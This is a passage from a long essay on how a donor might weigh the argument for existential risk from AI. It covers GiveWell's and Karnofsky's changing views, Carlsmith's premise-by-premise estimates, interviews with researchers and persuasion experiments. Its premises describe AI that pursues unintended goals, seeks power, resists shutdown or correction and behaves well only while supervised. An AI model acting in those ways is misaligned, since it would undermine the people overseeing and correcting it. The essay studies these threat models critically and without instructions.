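Suppose a donor starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a strong objection exists. If a search had only a 20 per cent chance of finding it, coming up empty lowers her estimate to 44 per cent; if the search had an 80 per cent chance, her estimate falls to 17 per cent. Eighteen short replies on a website are probably closer to the first case. Besides reading the replies on Edge, GiveWell had approached senior computer scientists and attended the Puerto Rico conference, but it did not publish all of its notes, so outsiders can't easily estimate *s*.

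GiveWell also directed readers to a longer collection, *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks today* (Muehlhauser 2015), which lists answers to critics including the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni, and labels what each had supposedly got wrong. These critics were much better qualified than most of the Edge group. But Muehlhauser, by then a GiveWell research analyst, had recently run MIRI, the organisation they were criticising. His label for another AI researcher, Pedro Domingos, was "Consciousness confusion? Not sure." GiveWell disclosed the connection, and said it agreed with much of the collection but had not examined it closely.

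### What GiveWell remained unsure of

GiveWell described its report as a "shallow overview" and called Bostrom's argument "highly speculative". It did not know when human-level AI would arrive or how quickly it would become superhuman. It noted that chess programs had taken decades to get from the level of a strong tournament player to beating everyone. Narrow systems, such as one that only reads scientific papers and proposes experiments, might transform the world before anyone built a general one. People might also build AI that gives advice before AI that acts on its own. Even a very intelligent machine with a bad goal might just tamper with its own reward signal instead of taking over.

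GiveWell also saw a substantial risk that early work would prove redundant, because researchers closer to the danger would understand it better. It still favoured preparing, because it considered the danger plausible and the stakes extremely large. That month it announced a grant of $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute to pay for research proposals that Musk's gift would not cover (GiveWell, *Future of Life Institute grant*, 2015). The institute had received about 300 applications asking for nearly $100 million in total.

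Readers can check much of this reasoning, but not all of it. GiveWell believed, for example, that nobody clearly knew how to build an advanced AI that acts on its own and avoids all such problems. It wrote in a footnote that its reasons "cannot be easily summarized" and came from reading and many informal conversations. Readers therefore had to trust GiveWell on that point because they could not judge the experts' reasons themselves.

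### Two readings of one letter

A document attached to the Puerto Rico open letter mentioned loss of control among many other research topics. GiveWell wasn't sure whether the signatories meant to support research on loss of control. If they did, it took that as a reason for more concern. If they didn't, it thought that signing without a public disclaimer suggested they had not engaged with the question. GiveWell saw this too as a reason to lean towards concern, because people well placed to examine the danger were failing to do so.

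This argument seems to count every possible result as support. If one result of a test would raise your confidence in a claim, the opposite result must lower it, because probability theory requires your confidence before the test to equal the average of your confidence after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. So if the only two possibilities were that the signatories endorsed the concern or had never considered it, both findings could not make the danger more probable.

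However, there is a third possibility, which is that the signatories had considered the danger and rejected it for good reasons. Karnofsky had suspected exactly this in 2012. Here is how a donor might have seen it before the letter appeared, with invented figures:

| What leading AI researchers have done | Chance of this | Probability of serious danger if so |
|---|---|---|
| Considered the danger and taken it seriously | 20% | 30% |
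| Not considered it | 40% | 15% |
| Considered it and rejected it for good reasons | 40% | 5% |

Her overall probability of serious danger is 14 per cent. If the letter convinces her that the third row is wrong, the probability rises to 20 per cent. It then rises to 30 per cent if she learns that the researchers take the danger seriously, or falls to 15 per cent if she learns that they have never considered it. Both final figures are above 14 per cent, so GiveWell's two readings can both hold, but only because the letter has excluded the reassuring possibility. Once it has, evidence that researchers hadn't thought about the danger should make her less worried.

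Several of the letter's signatories had considered the question and were doubtful. Mitchell and Dietterich both signed less than a year after giving GiveWell their objections. So did Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel that reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" but still wanted more research. Neither of GiveWell's two readings accounted for these people. A donor could not tell from their signatures whether their doubts were well founded, and had to go back to the reasons they gave.

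A signature may reveal little about the signer's later views. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Horvitz all signed the letter in 2015, and all three helped write *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They have plainly engaged with the subject now, but Bengio says he spent years after the letter playing the danger down.

### Danger and neglect

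GiveWell's second reading makes more sense as a point about neglect. If the people best placed to study a danger have ignored it, the easiest and most useful work may still need doing, although the danger itself is no more likely. In the earlier formula, *p* × *r* × *V*, neglect therefore raises *r*, the share of the probability of catastrophe that a new programme could remove, while endorsement by experts raises *p*, the probability itself.

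Suppose *p* would be 10 per cent if the signatories were already engaged with the problem, and a programme would remove one ten-thousandth of that risk. In a world of seven billion people, this would save 70,000 lives on average. If the signatories had ignored the problem, *p* might be only 4 per cent, but the programme might remove one two-thousandth of it, which would save 140,000. A donor could sensibly fund the programme in either case, but she could not say that either discovery would make it look better than she had thought. If she considered the two cases equally likely, her estimate beforehand should have been 105,000, and learning that the signatories were already engaged should lower it.

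Neglect is a reason to fund work on a risk only if there is already reason to think that *p* is not negligible. For example, people neglect the risk of invasion from the Moon, but nobody should fund a defence against it. GiveWell's reason to think that *p* was not negligible for AI came from Bostrom's argument and the weakness of the replies to it.

Karnofsky applied the rule correctly when it worked against the cause. He had just come to see the case for AI risk when the letter and Musk's gift made him worry that it might no longer be neglected. By May 2016 he had decided that the work under way was still "well short of what it productively could be".

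### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

In his September 2016 account for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky attributed most of the change to a new explanation for the experts' silence. He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in machine learning. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's subject, or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. This evidence was second-hand, but friends who worked in the field would know what their colleagues were like.

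The reception of Bostrom's book came closer to testing whether researchers had a strong rebuttal. Karnofsky had skimmed the book before publication and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, but more carefully. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore it or pan it. Instead it received a good deal of favourable attention, Russell agreed with its central worry, and friends reported that many of its points were new to their colleagues. If researchers had known of a strong rebuttal, they should have produced it then. Reports from Puerto Rico convinced him that none existed. He did not treat the open letter as an endorsement of Bostrom, because its wording was too broad.

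He also changed his mind about one of his own arguments. In 2012 he had suggested that future AI might work as a tool that answers questions rather than an agent that pursues goals, and he had guessed that this was the experts' hidden objection. When no AI researcher used it against Bostrom, he concluded that the distinction probably mattered less than he had thought. This inference is shaky, because by then he believed that most researchers hadn't considered AI risk, and people who haven't considered a question will fail to mention good objections as well as bad ones. His other reason was better. He had learned more about reinforcement learning, which he thought might make agents easier to build than tools.

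Finally, Karnofsky had come to trust some of the people involved. He thought MIRI had become a better organisation, and he admired how critically Carl Shulman, a researcher long concerned about AI risk, read the evidence. GiveWell's report also relied on two scientific advisers, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford. One of Karnofsky's housemates had worked at Bostrom's institute. He thought his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part, although it is hard for anyone to judge this about themselves.

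He concluded that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on AI risk, and that nobody had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. He also resolved to require less evidence in future before deciding that experts had ignored an unusual idea rather than refuted it. He had been too slow in this case, but one case is weak evidence for a general rule. Most strange ideas that experts ignore are probably wrong, and experts rarely have time to explain why.

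### Kaufman's month of interviews

Jeff Kaufman, a programmer and effective altruist, repeated the exercise in July 2017. He wanted to know why some people thought AI risk was a priority when most machine-learning researchers thought working on it was not yet useful. He read material recommended by people who were worried about the risk, interviewed people in both camps and published notes as he went.

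His first hypothesis was that the two sides disagreed about how far away human-level AI was, but *Superintelligence Risk Project Update II* (2017) reports that this was wrong. Etzioni's survey did not reveal this because it asked about dates.

The researchers Kaufman met were especially sceptical of MIRI's theoretical work. Michael Littman, one of the four experts Ramez Naam had quoted in 2015, told him that people worried about AI risk were making deductions that fitted together but that nobody had tested against the world. Littman argued that since nobody can tell whether this is progress, it probably isn't. This is a much better objection than his remark about computers "suddenly waking up", and Kaufman got it by talking to him at length. It bears mostly on *r*, though, because the danger could be real even if theory that nobody can test is a poor way to reduce it.

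Kaufman ended *Superintelligence Risk Project* (2017) unconvinced either way about whether AI risk should be a high priority. Highly qualified researchers confidently asserted things that others thought absurd, and he believed he would need much deeper knowledge of machine learning to tell who was right. He favoured slow, steady growth in the number of people working on safety.

Kaufman and Karnofsky had used similar methods and consulted some of the same people, since Kaufman thanks Amodei, Steinhardt and Shulman for their help. Yet Karnofsky made AI risk a major priority, while Kaufman remained undecided. Someone who asks experts for reasons still has to judge those reasons, and two careful people can weigh much the same ones differently.

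### Larger sets of interviews

In 2022 Vael Gates, then at Stanford, interviewed roughly 100 AI researchers and put the main arguments for AI risk to them instead of only asking for their opinions. The researchers were split over whether the arguments were valid. Some of those who disagreed accepted that a badly chosen goal could be dangerous, but expected developers to find and fix such problems as a normal part of building and testing a system. This objection is more useful to a donor than Pinker's because it is about whether anyone would release a machine with such a goal.

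A survey can also collect objections, with less effort but in less depth. Grace (2017) describes how her team asked machine-learning researchers to write down what they thought people worried about AI misunderstood most. People who are worried about AI are worth asking too, since they often know where their own case is weak. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 AI-safety experts, found more opposition to the field's standard views than the interviewer expected.

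Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to discuss AI that automates AI research and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt that growth would be explosive.

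The reasons are more informative than those counts. Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out research and deciding what research is worth doing, and many expected the second to be harder for AI. One doctoral student argued that nobody can recognise a revolutionary idea in advance, so it is hard to train a machine to recognise one. A donor can check that claim against what AI systems later do.

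Most researchers at the companies saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said their leaders encouraged them to discuss such scenarios, but a doctoral student said an academic who raised them might be "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Russell had described much the same fear of embarrassment in 2014. A donor who interviewed only academics could still have mistaken that fear for a considered rejection of the scenarios.

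### What an interviewer can miss

Whoever runs such an inquiry decides whom to ask. Field and colleagues found ten of their 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations, including contacts from an AI-safety training programme. They asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them, which helps, but about six in seven of those invited did not take part, so non-response bias could be substantial. GiveWell also asked its experts whom to speak to next, and Mitchell suggested Dietterich while Russell suggested Bostrom.

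The person asking the questions also interprets the answers. Field alone devised the categories for the 25 interviews, and used an AI model to sort participants' positions for the charts. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected AI with advanced research abilities to be increasingly reserved for internal use, but according to the results section, half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep such systems internal. The two figures may measure slightly different things, but readers can't tell without the transcripts. Experts can also withdraw what they said. One of Kaufman's interviewees worked with him through several drafts and then decided against publishing anything, so readers never saw those objections.

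Asking for objections misses what experts know but can't put into words. An engineer may be right that a proposed machine would never work but unable to explain why. An inquiry that counts only stated reasons favours people who argue for a living, such as Bostrom. Karnofsky knew this, and in his sceptical years had suspected that he and the people worried about AI were both giving too much weight to arguments that fitted "a particular kind of language".

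How much this matters depends on where the intuition comes from. By Kahneman and Klein's test, an AI researcher's hunch about what systems can do deserves some weight even without reasons, but a hunch about whether AI will kill everyone does not. One of the company researchers in Field's study said colleagues were convinced by watching progress from the inside and seeing old arguments against it turn out to be false. That experience is hard to pass on in an interview, but a donor can ask these researchers what it leads them to predict. When Field and colleagues asked participants what would change their minds, a professor said an AI that could write 10,000 lines of code and get them all right.

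## Judging the argument directly

Kaufman and Karnofsky heard reasons from many of the same people and still came to different conclusions, so a donor can't avoid weighing the argument for AI risk herself. Splitting the argument into separate claims helps, because she may know enough to judge only some of them.

### Four premises

The argument that Bostrom and Russell were making in 2014 and 2015 comes down to roughly four premises:

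1. People will eventually build machines far more capable than humans at the things that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion.
2. Such a machine may pursue a goal that differs from what its makers wanted.
3. Almost any goal gives a very capable machine reasons to gain resources and to stop people from switching it off or changing its goal.
4. People may fail to prevent this or to correct it in time.

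Bostrom's version adds that the machine might go from human-level to vastly superhuman very quickly. Russell's version requires fewer assumptions. Luke Muehlhauser quoted two of Russell's points in his December 2014 article for the World Economic Forum. One is that an AI's goals may not match human values, which are "very difficult to pin down". The other is that any sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and to gather materials and computing power, because these help it complete its task.

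Premises 2 and 4 only describe what may happen. To get a probability of catastrophe, the donor has to estimate how likely each possibility is, and some of those estimates take technical knowledge.

| Premise | Needs technical knowledge | An informed outsider can judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ability | Whether foreseeable methods can get there, and how soon | Whether there is any reason to think human ability is the upper limit |
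| 2. Wrong goal | Whether training tends to produce goals that developers did not intend | Whether intelligence alone would give a machine decent goals |
| 3. Power | Whether real systems will pursue goals consistently enough to plan far ahead | Whether resources and survival are useful for most goals |
| 4. Failure to stop it | How hard it is to detect and repair a bad goal | How companies and governments have handled earlier dangers |

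The argument is most convincing on the questions in the right-hand column. Someone can agree with Bostrom on the first three and still think catastrophe unlikely, because the technical questions and the record of companies and governments are both open. Muehlhauser admitted that Russell's points alone did not establish a serious threat, since the technical problems might look easier after a few more decades of research. The world might also cooperate to solve them, as it did to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

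### Preparing for something distant

None of the four premises includes a date for the machines' arrival. The "two mistakes" in the title of Muehlhauser's article are thinking that the case for research assumes human-level AI is coming soon, and thinking that it assumes machines will "wake up" and turn on people. He wanted research to start because he expected it to take several decades, like managing climate change, not because he expected the machines within 20 years.

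Suppose the research needed to prepare for very capable AI takes 30 years, and a donor gives such AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 30 years and a 35 per cent chance within 50. By her estimate, the AI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving before the research is finished if work starts now, and a 35 per cent chance if work starts in 20 years. Waiting therefore adds 25 percentage points to the chance of being unprepared, even though she thinks the AI is probably more than 50 years away. Uncertainty about the date strengthens the case for starting now. Russell made a similar point in a set of slides, saying that few AI researchers thought superintelligence was imminent but that breakthroughs are "notoriously hard to predict".

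The example assumes that work done now would still be useful when the machines arrive. If researchers can't make progress until they have seen something like the dangerous systems, starting early helps little. A short delay would also do little harm if people could see the machines coming and then work much faster. So when to start the research depends less on when the machines will arrive than on how much of the work people can do in advance, and AI researchers are in a good position to judge that.

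### Multiplying the premises

The probability that a whole chain of premises holds is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second if the first is true, times the probability of the third if the first two are true, and so on. Here are three people's invented estimates for this century:

| Premise, assuming those above it | Optimist | Donor | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People build machines far more capable than humans | 70% | 80% | 90% |
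| 2. A powerful one has a seriously wrong goal | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| 3. It seeks power and resists correction | 35% | 50% | 70% |
| 4. People fail to stop it, with catastrophic results | 15% | 25% | 40% |
| All four | 0.9% | 4% | 15% |

The optimist and the pessimist are each within 20 percentage points of the donor on every premise, but their final answers differ by a factor of about 16. Small disagreements compound because the estimates are multiplied together. If one person's estimate is one and a half times another's at each of four steps, their final answers differ by a factor of about five, and with six steps the factor is about eleven. The donor's 4 per cent is therefore much less precise than it looks.

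Multiplying the estimates is more useful for finding out where people disagree. Adding ten percentage points to premise 4 would raise the donor's answer by 40 per cent, while adding ten to premise 1 would raise it by only 12.5 per cent. If her estimates are roughly right, she'll learn more by studying how societies respond to dangerous technology than by reading another forecast of when AI will overtake people.

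Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, carried out this exercise with six premises in a 2021 report on power-seeking AI. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters for their own figures. Carlsmith compares the two sets in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023):

| By 2070, assuming the premises above | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
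|---|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI that makes and carries out plans | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Unsafe ones seek power and do at least $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They take power from all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
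| Product | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises, which include the most technical ones, a combined probability of 42 per cent, compared with Carlsmith's 21 per cent. Their combined probability for the last three was about 50 times lower than his. Most of this gap concerns whether a dangerous system would get out of control and whether people could contain it. Carlsmith regards the last premise as largely a question of ethics and was disinclined to defer to forecasters on it.

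Other reviewers of the report disagreed even more. Twelve reviewers read the same unusually careful argument, and their estimates differed by a factor of nearly four million. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest, 0.00002 per cent, and Nate Soares, now the president of MIRI, gave the highest, more than 77 per cent.

### Premises that stand or fall together

Multiplying the probabilities gives the wrong answer if the donor forgets that each one should assume the earlier steps have happened. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that very capable AI is hard to control. If it is hard, a wrong goal, power-seeking and a failure to stop it each have a 90 per cent chance. If it is easy, each has a 10 per cent chance. The overall probability of each is then 50 per cent, and multiplying the three gives 12.5 per cent. The right answer is half of 0.9³ plus half of 0.1³, or 36.5 per cent,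 which is nearly three times as high. If the first two have happened, she should be almost sure that AI is hard to control, so the probability of the third is 89 per cent, not 50.

Soares accuses Carlsmith of a version of this mistake in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain will put each step near 50 per cent, so a six-step argument yields about 1.5 per cent and a three-step argument 12.5 per cent, whatever the subject. Soares found the effect in his own estimates, which came to 77 per cent with three premises and 69 per cent with six. He adds that someone could just as easily list the things that must all go right. If survival needs enough time, an easy technical problem and a competent research community, with probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, then humanity has only a 22.5 per cent chance of surviving.

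Carlsmith answered that some claims do need many things to happen. The chance of being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery, should be tiny. He also doubted that survival needs all three of Soares's conditions, since people might solve an easy problem quickly or without much competence. Both men have a point. A donor can check her reasoning by estimating the probability of catastrophe from what must go wrong, then the probability of survival from what must go right. If the two don't add up to about 100 per cent, she has made a mistake somewhere.

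A chain of premises also leaves out every disaster that happens in another way. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or release one by accident. People might use an obedient AI to start a war. For this reason the Alignment Newsletter described Carlsmith's 5 per cent as a lower bound. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a commenter quotes Carlsmith as saying that power-seeking scenarios outside his premises might add a percentage point or two. The commenter still found 95 per cent confidence in safety "an awful lot". But the 5 per cent is a lower bound only if the estimates Carlsmith multiplied to get it aren't too high, and the superforecasters thought that several of them were.

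### When a convincing argument is no evidence

Some people think donors shouldn't try to judge the argument themselves. Scott Alexander gave the best-known reason in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay he first posted in January 2013. When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and found him obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed obviously correct too, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He got out of this cycle by reading other cranks, whose theories were equally convincing but contradicted one another. Most of them had to be false, so he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He now accepts what the professors say about it and refuses to let clever arguments change his mind.

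Finding an argument convincing is evidence for its conclusion only if true arguments convince you more often than false ones. Suppose the donor starts with a 5 per cent probability of AI risk and finds Bostrom's book convincing. If true arguments of this kind convince her 80 per cent of the time and false ones 20 per cent, she should move to about 17 per cent. If false ones convince her 60 per cent of the time, she should move only to between 6 and 7 per cent. She could get a rough idea of how often false arguments convince her by counting the ambitious theories that have won her over and checking how many she still believes.

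Alexander trusted his own reasoning in most cases and applied this policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knew little about. He was also glad that some people never learn helplessness, since nobody else would notice if a basic assumption of society were wrong. He later defended the case for AI risk in public.

His policy worked for ancient history because he could defer to archaeologists who had spent careers on the period and had answered Velikovsky in detail. In 2015 there were no comparable experts on AI risk. Most AI researchers had barely looked at the argument, and those who had were divided. A donor who refused to judge it would have been left with her earlier estimate of the risk. That might have been 5 per cent or one in a million, and choosing between them is itself a judgement about the subject. A donor who doubts her ability to judge the argument still has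 good reason to move slowly and to distrust the steps she can't check.

### Who looks for the arguments

The forecaster Nuño Sempere raised a different problem in an essay on why very high estimates of AI risk made him uneasy. A small, clever community had spent years developing arguments that AI would be disastrous, and no comparable group had put the same effort into arguments that it wouldn't. A neuroscientist or engineer who thinks the case is nonsense goes back to work instead of spending five years writing a rebuttal. Christian apologists have a similar advantage. Far more people work full-time on defending Christianity than on refuting it, so a newcomer who compares the published arguments will often find the defenders better prepared.

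If one side puts in ten times as many hours, you would expect it to have more, and more polished, arguments even if the other side were right. The donor therefore shouldn't infer much from Bostrom's supporters having an answer to every objection. This also weakens Goldman's advice to watch which expert can answer the other's objections. GiveWell's search for counter-arguments partly corrected this imbalance, but it mostly found what sceptics had written in their spare time.

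One reader replied to Sempere that this selection effect mattered less now that the field was older, because later arguments seldom change the picture as much as early ones can, and anyone can now examine the main ones directly. That seems right about arguments that need only careful thought, but it is less convincing about objections that take technical work to develop, which outsiders are least able to supply. AI companies and university departments also have the opposite selection effect, since people who think the technology will kill everyone are less likely to apply. Sempere still thought the danger was real. He put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at around 10 per cent, and objected to people who said 80.

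### Garfinkel's second look

Ben Garfinkel became interested in AI risk because he read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Later, as a researcher at Bostrom's institute, he re-examined the reasoning and found it weaker than he had thought. In a 2018 talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, he called the published arguments "not decisive", although people were already changing careers because of them. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) presents his objections at length.

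He thought the classic accounts assumed that AI would change little for years, and then within a month or even a day somebody would have a machine with roughly human abilities, which would soon surpass everyone. If abilities improve gradually instead, developers should see small failures before large ones, and the first machine that can do everything a person can will appear in a world already full of capable systems. This objection mainly weakens premise 4.

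He objected to premise 2 by pointing out that the owner in the paperclip story gives a goal to a machine that is already superintelligent. Machine learning works more or less the other way round, because developers shape a system's behaviour while it becomes more capable. Nobody can write down exact rules for recognising a face or flying a helicopter, but machines have learned to do both. The difficulty of stating human values precisely is therefore a poor reason to think a machine couldn't learn them.

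Premise 3 often rests on the claim that power would be useful for most possible goals. Garfinkel replied that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open. Engineers don't pick designs at random, so you can't learn much about the one they will choose by counting the possible designs. Some researchers have since tried to support the premise with mathematical theorems, but Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that these theorems don't support the conclusion people draw from them.

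There are reasonable answers to all three objections. A machine can learn what people want without being motivated to do it, and people who train AI select for behaviour that looks good to them, which may not be good. Gradual progress gives warning, but people don't always act on warnings, and Garfinkel himself mentioned climate change as an example. Soares thought even a disaster would not be enough. He cited the pandemic, which did about $10 trillion of damage, and predicted that it would not lead the world to ban risky virus research. Carlsmith thought people might react more strongly, as they did to the much smaller accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. Historians and political scientists could help settle that disagreement without knowing how to train a neural network.

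Garfinkel still considered AI safety one of the best causes available, because the danger was plausible and he estimated that fewer than a hundred people were working on the technical and political problems with the very long term in mind. But he was uneasy about urging people to abandon other good work because of arguments that few experts had examined in print. He also warned of "justification drift", in which a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons change. The technology changed a great deal after 2014, so new reasons aren't suspicious in themselves. A better test is whether believers became less confident when an old argument weakened, before they had found a new one.

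### Two experiments in persuasion

*AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports Alexander's 2016 test of whether essays about AI risk change people's minds. About 3,600 readers of his blog each read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four made the case for AI risk, including a draft of his own. The fifth, used as a placebo, was an essay by the physicist Sean Carroll arguing that we may not be living in a computer simulation.

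Readers' concern about AI risk rose by an average of half a point on a scale from 1 to 10. All four essays on AI raised concern significantly more than the placebo, but none did significantly better than the others, although one was only about a fifth as long. A month later, about two thirds of the effect remained among the 2,347 people who came back. Readers also became slightly more inclined to think that a superintelligent AI would turn hostile (from 6.4 to 6.8) and that it would win (from 6.8 to 7.1).

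The essays concentrated on different steps of the argument, so Alexander was surprised to find little sign that any essay affected the steps it discussed more than the others. The data were noisy, but this is roughly what you would expect if readers came away with a general feeling that AI was worrying and raised all their answers to match. A commenter suggested that readers were instead being polite to a blogger they liked. Most participants already knew the subject well, so the experiment is weak evidence about newcomers.

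In a newer study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about why superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counter-arguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed surveys both before and after the event. They estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded.

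The median answer moved from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band. That sounds like a large change, but the bands were wide. The average rose by only about six points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times. Prior knowledge made a clear difference:

| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Went down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
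| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The last row represents two people changing their minds, which is too few to show that experts saw flaws in the argument. People who have heard a case many times have usually already updated on it. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and started out ten times as worried as the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this, and the possibility that people felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Soares was also measuring the success of his own talk.

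### Why being persuaded proves little

Kestin and Soares found that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, and they take this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. They may well be right, but a gifted speaker for a false theory, such as Velikovsky, might have produced the same result.

Neither study could show whether the audience was responding to good reasoning. Testing that would require giving similar people an equally well-written argument with a serious flaw and seeing whether they were less convinced. Alexander's placebo was about something else, so it showed that essays on AI risk have an effect, but not that readers can tell a sound one from an unsound one. Someone could also give half of the readers the best available rebuttal afterwards. If their concern immediately returned to its earlier level, the first essay had persuaded them mostly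 because they hadn't seen a reply to it.

The same caution applies to people who remain unpersuaded. They may have found a flaw in the argument, or they may have learned to reject any argument with a strange conclusion.

### Checking the premises against real systems

A donor in 2014 had little evidence beyond the arguments themselves, but by 2026 she could check some of the premises against working AI. Premise 1 has gained the most support. As Kestin and Soares note, AI reached the standard needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters in 2021 expected, and it has made new contributions to theoretical physics.

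The evidence on premise 2 is more mixed. Language models learn from human writing and usually understand what a loosely worded request means, which fits Garfinkel's picture better than Bostrom's factory. Kestin asked Soares at Harvard whether this gave such models a head start in understanding human values. It might, but a model that understands a request can still pursue something else. AI agents now work through long tasks on their own, so developers can watch for that, and for the power-seeking in premise 3, in ways that were impossible before such agents existed. But an agent's good behavior while it is weak and supervised is less useful evidence of how an agent would behave if it could get away with behaving badly.

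To assess premise 4, the donor can look at what companies and governments do. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence is directly relevant, and the donor needs no technical training to understand it.

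## Deference and independent reasoning within effective altruism

Effective altruists were used to weighing arguments for themselves, whatever the authorities thought. Charity Navigator, an American rating service, looked at things like overheads and financial transparency and declined to say whether one cause deserved money more than another, but effective altruists ranked causes anyway. In *#18 David Thorstad*, Pierson and Gibert interviewed Thorstad, the philosopher whose estimate of AI risk was the lowest among Carlsmith's reviewers. He praised the movement for accepting that a donor has to decide what matters.

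He also praised the opposite habit of relying on academic evidence. GiveWell used researchers' trials to judge whether mosquito nets prevent malaria, rather than trying to work it out from first principles. Some of the movement's leaders were humble about their own judgement too. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Inadequacy and Modesty*, quotes the head of an effective altruism organisation who expected to be wrong about half the time on questions that divide experts. The chapter opens *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book that argues against that kind of humility.

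### A charge of selective deference

A critic could say that effective altruists deferred to experts only when it suited them. They trusted specialists on malaria, but on AI they dismissed the specialists who were unworried and quoted the ones who agreed with them. Luke Muehlhauser cited Russell's textbook as a sign that the field was starting to agree, but his later collection of replies listed what LeCun, Ng and Etzioni had supposedly got wrong. Karnofsky treated the experts' silence as a reason to doubt the Singularity Institute in 2012, but by 2016 he had found reasons to discount it.

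The charge of inconsistency partly confuses trusting experts with using their evidence. An outsider can see from a trial of mosquito nets how many children survived, but no AI researcher had a comparable result about extinction. Someone can consistently accept the trial's result and ignore the researcher's hunch.

But if effective altruists believed malaria researchers because of their data, as this defence holds, the lack of data on AI should have made them less confident about AI risk. Thorstad similarly objects to the movement's turn to longtermism, the view that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the very distant future, because he thinks the evidence for it is weaker. The turn involved a lot of money. Pierson and Gibert report that Open Philanthropy increased its grants on global catastrophic risks by 700 per cent between 2019 and 2022, although most of the movement's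 funding still went to global health.

### Reasons for treating AI differently

AI researchers get little feedback on their forecasts of catastrophe, which is a good reason to give those forecasts less weight than a malaria researcher's opinion of bed nets. But the same reason applies equally to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Gregory Lewis, an effective altruist who was researching biological catastrophes, asks anyone who dismisses the experts, "How are you better?" He points out in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) that a flaw in the experts doesn't help your case if you share it.

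Effective altruists could also say that AI researchers had no consensus to defer to. Lewis would accept that, but he thinks people should have little confidence in any answer when experts disagree. A donor followed this advice if they thought the chance of catastrophe was perhaps 5 per cent and could be far higher or lower, but not if they were nearly certain of disaster or of safety.

High stakes can justify acting on a small probability, but they don't make it larger. People also tend to apply the argument from high stakes selectively. Lewis gives the existence of God a probability of about 10 per cent, partly because some very thoughtful people believe in it. Carl Shulman suggested to him that someone with that view might do theological research to look for a way to gain infinite value. Lewis answered that virtually no believers recommend this. A donor who finds his answer too convenient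 should check whether her own reasons for following a worried minority on AI would also commit her to theology.

It matters when people adopted these justifications, because it is easy to design a rule that fits an answer you already have. Karnofsky does fairly well by this standard. He asked for expert support while still a sceptic, and he changed his mind after Bostrom's book got a better reception than he would have predicted. However, he described that prediction only afterwards, and he adopted his general rule about experts who ignore unusual ideas after he had changed his mind. Yudkowsky had worried about AI for years before he published his theory of when to distrust experts, so AI is a poor test of the theory.

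A donor can test her reasoning by imagining that in 2015 AI researchers had been terrified and effective altruists calm. If she would have taken the researchers' fear seriously, she can't dismiss their calm merely because they lacked feedback. The same test applies to anyone who now quotes worried researchers after years of saying that researchers were the wrong people to ask. There may be a good reason for the switch, such as that Bengio changed his mind after seeing what ChatGPT could do, but it has to be based on what the researchers learned rather than which side they joined.

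### Lewis's argument for modesty

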